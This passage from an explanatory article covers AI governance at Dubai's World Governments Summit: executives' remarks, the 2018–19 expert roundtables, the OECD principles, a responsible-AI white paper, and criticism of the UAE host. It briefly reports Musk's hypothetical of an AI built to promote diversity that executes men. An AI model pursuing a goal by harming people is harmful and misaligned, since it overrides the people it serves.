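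Both speakers in 2026 also denied that investment in AI was a bubble. Tsai, the more cautious of the two, said this held if models continued on their current path, and he doubted whether companies could earn enough from consumers' monthly subscriptions.

### Altman's proposal for a global watchdog

Altman made the most specific proposal for AI governance of any of the executives. Speaking to Al Olama the day after Huang, he repeated his call for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. According to *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'* (Combs, 2024), the body would oversee the most powerful AI and could decide what audits and safety measures a superintelligent system would need before deployment. Musk had warned against this kind of cooperation between governments a year earlier.

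Altman thought the UAE was well placed to lead the discussions. He also suggested it become a regulatory sandbox, a place where developers test new systems and governments write rules after seeing what goes wrong. Al Olama replied that Dubai had already started something similar. When Altman said he would like to hold a one-day conference of experts in the country, Al Olama told him, "Consider it done", according to Abdulla (2024) in *Dubai*.

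A watchdog would set safety conditions before a system is released, whereas a sandbox would let people gain experience with the system before setting rules. The two approaches are compatible if the sandbox is only for systems whose failures people can contain. Altman did not say which systems he would include.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was less worried about killer robots than about "very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI systems used throughout society do great harm without anyone intending it. He said that companies like OpenAI should not be in charge of writing the rules, and that the world needed an action plan within a few years, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024).

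The same report pointed out that the two men did not mention the UAE's tight control of speech, which affects the information that chatbots learn from, or the spying allegations that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had faced over its links to a mobile phone app. Altman also had a reason to avoid offending his hosts. He was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip manufacturing and was reportedly courting the UAE as an investor, according to The Circuit's report from the summit, later included in its *UAE pushes artificial intelligence use in all government agencies* (2025). Al Olama opened the session by joking that he too was looking for $7 trillion.

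### Pichai, Li and Musk in 2025

Pichai told Al Olama that no technology would affect a country's economy as much as AI, according to Inc. Arabia's *Sundar Pichai And HE Omar AlOlama Discuss The Future Of AI* (2025). He also discussed quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and said it was "too early to regulate the technology". He advised governments to understand quantum computing and start preparing for it, according to World Governments Summit's *Elon Musk talks ‘tech support’ governance as world leaders champion innovation-driven reforms* (2025).

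Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke mainly about costs, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a low-cost model. He said the expense of developing AI had pushed Chinese companies to find cheaper methods. His remark that nobody knows "when and where innovations come from" was encouraging for smaller countries, though the published reports include no specific advice for them.

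Musk, now in charge of President Trump's campaign to cut the American government, returned that year, and Al Olama interviewed him. Musk called for the government to "delete entire agencies". He still spoke of AI's dangers, but his example was a hypothetical system, designed to promote diversity at all costs, that decided too many men held power and executed them, as AP reported in *Elon Musk calls for the US to 'delete entire agencies'* (2025).

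Musk's tone had changed since 2023. He now had an AI company, xAI, and promised that its next chatbot, Grok 3, would be "scary smart". In 2017 he had worried about how people would find meaning without jobs, but now he looked forward to humanoid robots that would provide almost unlimited goods and a "universal high-income" (Saseendran, 2025, *Elon Musk asks US to ‘delete all agencies, mind its own business’*). None of the reports describes him repeating his request for an AI regulator. He argued for less regulation in general but didn't talk about AI rules in particular, so this doesn't strictly contradict his earlier position.

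### Who gets the stage

Company leaders spoke at the summit long before 2024. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, spoke in 2017, and Al Olama appeared with Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, in 2023. But the best-known AI sessions have become more one-sided. In 2018 Kelly gave an enthusiastic introduction, and Russell and Yampolskiy also gave talks. Since 2024 the sessions with the most press coverage have featured people who run AI companies or invest in technology.

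This shows a change in who gets the most attention, but it doesn't prove that the summit stopped inviting safety researchers. The prominent interviews are a handful among hundreds of sessions, and the 2025 summit also included a gathering of 100 AI experts. Researchers who worry about AI may well have spoken at smaller or private meetings, where fewer ministers and journalists would have heard them.

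Some company leaders and officials also warned about AI. Musk and Altman called for oversight more directly than Russell did in his published remarks. In 2025 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said it was still unclear whether AI would turn out to be a great story or a nightmare. But most of the executives' recorded advice since 2025 has been about using, owning or paying for AI, with much less about controlling it.

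A bigger weakness is that none of the sessions in the table put an executive opposite a critic. The usual interviewer was a minister responsible for building up the UAE's AI industry. Al Olama told Huang that his government "completely" subscribed to the idea of sovereign AI. A minister in that position can ask good questions about what a technology will do, but has little reason to ask a potential investor or supplier about its failures.

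The summit does offer more variety in nationality. In 2025, the leaders of Baidu and Alibaba spoke at the same event as those of Google and Oracle, while the United States and China were competing fiercely over AI. Governments aligned with neither country could compare the two approaches, and Li's and Tsai's emphasis on cheap or open models usefully balanced Huang's emphasis on infrastructure.

The executives had commercial reasons to attend. Middle East AI News' *Google CEO & AI minister to discuss AI's future impact* describes the summit as a key event for companies trying to establish themselves in AI, and several appearances coincided with business in Dubai. Tesla opened orders in the UAE during Musk's 2017 visit, and Nvidia's data-centre agreement became public on the day Huang spoke. In his 2025 session, Musk announced the "Dubai Loop", an underground transport network that the city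 agreed to explore with his tunnelling firm, the Boring Company.

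## What the summit has contributed to AI governance, and how it has been judged

The summit's most substantial work on AI governance took place away from the main stage, in expert meetings in February 2018 and February 2019. One of these meetings contributed to the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Published accounts of the meetings credit Omar Al Olama or his ministry and don't mention Al Gergawi.

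### The Global Governance of AI Roundtable

Al Olama convened the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable on 10 February 2018. The Future Society, a think tank at the Harvard Kennedy School, helped organise it. Almost 100 experts from over 20 countries spent the day discussing how to govern AI and how to use it in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and law, according to The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018). The organisers hoped to produce a roadmap that countries around the world would eventually adopt. In a later proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, The Future Society wrote that Al Olama had commissioned the roundtable and received a report and action plan from it.

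The organisers summarised that report in a brief for the next year's participants. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached the brief to his account of the Dubai meetings. The experts of 2018 wanted to build AI governance in layers. Governments would derive ethical principles from basic values, such as equal rights and dignity, then turn the principles into laws and norms, and finally into technical standards and codes of practice. The experts also suggested regulatory sandboxes, government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems, and data exchanges through which people could control the use of their data.

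The report left open which values the whole world should uphold and who could legitimately choose them. The layered plan depends on the answers, because countries that disagree about privacy or free speech will also disagree about rules based on those values.

Preparations for the second roundtable began in October 2018. The organisers drafted background papers on 14 topics and assigned each participant to four of them. They planned one round of calls to improve the papers and pick out the most pressing questions, and another to prepare practical proposals for Dubai. The topics included the geopolitics of AI, the use of AI in the courts, the adoption of AI in developing countries, and the governance of AGI development.

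*Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019) reports that about 250 experts met in 14 groups on 10 February 2019. Havrda, who worked on policy at the AI company GoodAI, chaired a group on economic and social change. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, chaired a session on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, joined that session, and Emerj (2019) reported that people from OpenAI were also at the event. Researchers who worried about advanced AI therefore took part in the summit, though in closed sessions. Faggella noted that AGI was still not the main concern of people working on AI policy.

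Havrda's most ambitious conclusion was that countries should build AGI together in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. This would bring the best researchers together and make strong security easier. A separate body of governments, businesses, non-profits and members of the public could agree on how to share the benefits. Havrda recognised that private developers would need incentives to join but did not say what would persuade a company that expected to build AGI first.

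His own group suggested smaller measures. Governments could require a human to take part in some personal services, to protect consumers. They could also tax companies according to how much of their users' attention they take up, which might push them to offer more value for that time. Havrda thought experts understood the immediate risks of AI and the risk of human extinction better than the dangers in between, so governments would struggle to know when to act.

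Juárez Mojica attended four other sessions. In one, participants compared standards written by regulators with standards that researchers and companies develop and regulators later adopt. In another, on how governments could use AI, he suggested using smart cameras to improve public safety in countries such as Mexico.

The organisers also wanted the roundtable to become "the world's authoritative forum" for dialogue and policy on AI governance, which they said would require annual meetings. No third roundtable seems to have taken place, and when the summit returned after its two-year gap, its AI meetings had other names. There is also no sign that the organisers finished the governance framework "with international legitimacy" promised in the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*.

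The discussions may have contributed to AI Commons, a project to help anyone use AI to solve problems. Banifatemi's *Background on AI and Data Commons* lists a February 2019 roundtable in Dubai on AI and data sharing as an early step in the project. One of the 14 topics that month was moving from shared data to an "AI Commons".

### The OECD expert group in Dubai

The OECD's expert group on AI (AIGO) held its last meeting in Dubai on 8 and 9 February 2019, just before the second roundtable. The OECD's digital policy committee had decided in May 2018 to set up the group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities joined. The group had met twice in Paris and once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the Dubai meeting, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*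 (2019).

Over a day and a half, the group went through the latest draft of its principles and approved it in general. Juárez Mojica helped lead a subgroup that wrote a definition of AI. The definition had to be technically sound, clear to people outside the field and flexible enough to still apply as technology changed. The subgroup finished a proposal in Dubai, with diagrams to explain it.

The OECD's committee then drafted a formal recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other parts of the organisation and approved the text in Paris. World Privacy Forum's *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019) dates this approval to 15 March, after "more than two years of work". Ministers adopted the recommendation on 22 May.

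The OECD AI Principles ask those who develop and use AI to:

- pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet
- respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- be open about how their systems work
- keep the systems secure and safe
- take responsibility for them

The 2019 text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

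The principles are not legally binding, but they have been influential. The G20 drew on them in June 2019, and they now have 47 adherents, according to the OECD. In 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system to cover systems that have implicit objectives and those that generate content. The European Union used this definition in its AI Act, according to an OECD (2024) report. The UAE was not among the first 42 countries to adopt the principles. Those were the OECD's 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

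### How much credit the host deserves

The UAE deserves a little credit for the OECD's AI principles. In its list of the expert group's members, the OECD thanks the UAE's AI ministry and an MIT research programme for hosting one meeting each. That seems about right, since it would be odd to call the principles an MIT achievement on the same basis. The experts would almost certainly have finished their draft if they had met in another city instead of Dubai. The OECD started the project, the group did most of its work elsewhere, and the committee wrote the legal text after the Dubai meeting.

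The best argument for giving the UAE more credit is that it also took part in the work. Cyrus Hodes, an adviser to Al Olama, was a member of the group, although the UAE does not belong to the OECD. A year earlier he had directed the AI Initiative, the part of The Future Society that helped run the first roundtable. The Future Society's president, Nicolas Miailhe, was also in the group as an invited expert. Ideas from the roundtable could easily have reached the OECD through the two men, but no published record shows that either changed the text.

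The summit made it easy for experts to meet. UNESCO and the engineers' association IEEE met in Dubai during the same few days to discuss how to teach ethics to engineers. Juárez Mojica took part in that meeting, the OECD group, the roundtable and the summit itself on one trip. For an official from a country with a small AI budget, being able to combine meetings in this way may have been the most useful thing about the event.

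### The white paper on responsible AI

The summit's next detailed document on AI governance came from another closed meeting. The UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* describes a round table of 33 named delegates. The white paper does not date the meeting, but it was probably in February 2024, since the paper mentions Britain's AI summit of November 2023 and lists Jensen Huang, who spoke in Dubai in 2024, as a delegate.

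Most of the delegates came from companies. They included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir; and executives from Microsoft, Amazon and G42. Ministers from Egypt, Colombia and Mauritania also took part. Al Olama's foreword mentions experts from non-governmental organisations, but no campaign group or AI safety organisation appears on the list of delegates.

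The delegates wanted a global ethical code for AI, preferably under the UN. They had already counted about 160 sets of ethical guidelines and feared that countries would end up with conflicting rules. They thought that until there was a code, governments should rely mainly on existing regulations and not legislate for "low or non-existing risk".

Delegates based part of this advice on how chatbots work. A chatbot builds its answer by repeatedly ranking possible next words. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it produces the explanation the same way, so the explanation may be false. Delegates concluded that lawmakers would find it easier to regulate the uses of AI than the data and methods behind it. They still wanted an audit trail for serious decisions, such as those in criminal justice, so that people could find and challenge mistakes.

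Their other main recommendation was to make AI open-source wherever possible. They cited Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, as proof that open software can be reliable without strict regulation. The delegates' own discussion revealed a weakness in this comparison. When Linux fails, programmers can read its code to find out why, but they can download an open AI model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Openness also suited some of those present, since Meta gave away its models and Nvidia sold the chips that run them.

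The paper is least convincing on safety. It reports a "consistent message" that people had nothing to fear from AI because its ability to deal with the real world was limited. But delegates also expected major progress within five years on systems that could reason, remember and understand the world. If they were right, their reassurance would soon be out of date. The paper gives governments little advice on controlling these more capable systems.

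The meeting was partly a sales event, but delegates from developing countries also used it to complain that only 2% of the text used to train language models was in Spanish. An Estonian delegate made a similar point about small European languages. The technical experts answered that smaller models trained on less but better data could help.

The white paper is not binding. Al Olama's office published it "for informational purposes only", and none of the governments or companies signed its recommendations.

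### Agreements since 2024

Most AI agreements announced at the summit since then have been commercial. At the 2025 summit, the Dubai Future Foundation, where Al Gergawi is managing director, signed a memorandum with IBM to help make Dubai a global centre for AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation, IBM join forces to make Dubai global AI hub* (2025). At the 2026 summit, G42 announced a new computing centre.

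According to the Dubai Media Office, the 2026 programme also included a closed session with the International Monetary Fund on preparing countries for AI, a high-level dialogue between the OECD and the EU, and 36 reports with outside partners. Khaleej Times' *High-level dialogue at World Government Summit calls for AI* (2026) reported that participants in a separate discussion on AI and social impact agreed that shared standards were still critical. Middle East Online reported that the first day ended in a "powerful international consensus", but this was about preferring cooperation to competition and long-term thinking to quick fixes. The attending governments do not seem to have adopted any declaration on AI at the summit.

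### The case for the summit

Nearly all the published praise comes from people with a connection to the event. Hodes called the first roundtable a "seminal event" in a press release from the organisation that helped run it. Faggella, who thought the organisers had done an excellent job in 2019, was a guest. The claim that delegates saw the UAE as an "ideal convening entity" for global AI governance appears in the UAE government's own white paper. An editorial in The National (2026), a UAE newspaper, praised the summit for helping governments become "nimble, agile and successful". Altman, who praised the UAE, was also a guest and had a business interest there.

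They may still be right. The guest lists show that the summit brings together an unusual mix of people. Few other events put ministers from Mauritania and Colombia at a table with the head of Nvidia. The OECD, which had no need to flatter the UAE, found Dubai a suitable place to finish its experts' work. Juárez Mojica was also a guest, but he told his own agency in his report that the trip had given him first-hand information for Mexico's future AI strategy.

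Bringing people together is useful mainly if it leads to something. Praise for the summit is mostly about who attended and how well they talked, with few examples of a government changing a law or policy as a result.

### The case against it

Independent criticism of the summit's work on AI is scarce. The closest examples are press reports on individual sessions, such as those with Huang and Altman. Human rights groups have written much more about the UAE itself and other events it hosts than about the summit.

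Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) argues that the UAE hosts global events to improve its reputation while preventing scrutiny of its abuses. The argument is about the country's events in general. Human Rights Watch (2018) had earlier attacked a different Dubai conference, the World Tolerance Summit, as hypocritical. It pointed out that a UAE court had sentenced the human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison in May 2018 for offences related to free speech. The sentencing came three months after the first AI roundtable.

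Surveillance matters more directly to a forum on AI. Before the COP28 climate conference in Dubai, Human Rights Watch (2023) warned that the authorities might monitor delegates' messages and online posts, and that negotiations were unlikely to succeed if people could not talk without fear. ECDHR's *The BRIDGE Summit and the Paradox of Digital Freedom in the UAE*, which is about another Emirati event, criticises the state's use of AI to watch public spaces. The same laws apply to guests of the World Governments Summit, though neither group was writing about it. An expert at the summit who wanted to criticise the UAE's use of AI surveillance would have good reason to hesitate.

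The UAE responded to such worries about COP28 by saying there would be "safe spaces where all voices may be heard", but this did not reassure Human Rights Watch (2023), which quoted the statement. A better defence is that global rules on AI will need the agreement of governments that restrict speech, so experts have to meet them somewhere. This is a good reason to attend, but it does not make Dubai a good place to discuss surveillance.

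Closed meetings are easier to defend because officials often speak more honestly in private. The organisers also produced reports on the first roundtable and the responsible AI meeting. But the white paper does not name the delegates behind most opinions, so readers cannot tell whether a company was arguing for its own products.

The UAE's commercial interest in AI is a more serious problem. The government chooses the summit's guests and subjects, and it also wants investment, data centres and customers for its AI companies. Other countries that host AI summits have AI industries too, but in Dubai the government's interviews with AI executives, its business agreements and its discussions of AI rules are all part of one event, and no outside body sets the agenda.

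### Other forums on AI

Other international meetings on AI have also ended without binding results. Britain began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and India held the latest in New Delhi in February 2026. At the New Delhi summit, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits and keeping the technology secure, according to The National (2026). An AFP report in Aletihad, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), said the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI.

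The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The attendance figures below come from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the mandate and the date of the next session come from the United Nations.

| | World Governments Summit | AI summits since Bletchley Park | UN dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | the UAE government's own initiative | the host government's invitation, with different hosts | a General Assembly resolution |
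| Participants in 2026 | over 6,250 people, over 150 governments | 86 countries endorsed the declaration | over 3,000 people, 163 country delegations |
| Agreed text on AI | none known | a non-binding declaration | a summary by the two chairs |
| Follow-up | next edition in February 2027 | voluntary initiatives | second session in May 2027 |

The Dubai summit compares well on attendance, though most of its guests come for subjects other than AI. It is weakest at producing agreed texts. Governments produced a declaration in New Delhi just over two weeks after the Dubai summit closed, and even a vague declaration gives campaigners and other governments something to quote when a country breaks its commitments.

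The UN dialogue has the strongest mandate, because the General Assembly created it. It produces a chairs' summary, which is weaker than a text that governments have negotiated and endorsed, and it does not cover military uses of AI. But it can draw on a new international scientific panel on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. By November 2026 new chairs were planning the second session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Dubai summit has no comparable panel, and nobody outside the UAE government is responsible for checking what became of the previous year's ideas.

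The UAE also takes part in these other forums. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Majed Al Mesmar, the head of its telecommunications regulator and a delegate at the responsible AI meeting, co-chaired an earlier AI governance dialogue in Geneva with France's AI envoy, according to Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*. At the UN dialogue in 2026, Al Olama called for prioritizing access to technology and infrastructure, as reported by Combs (2026), in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*.
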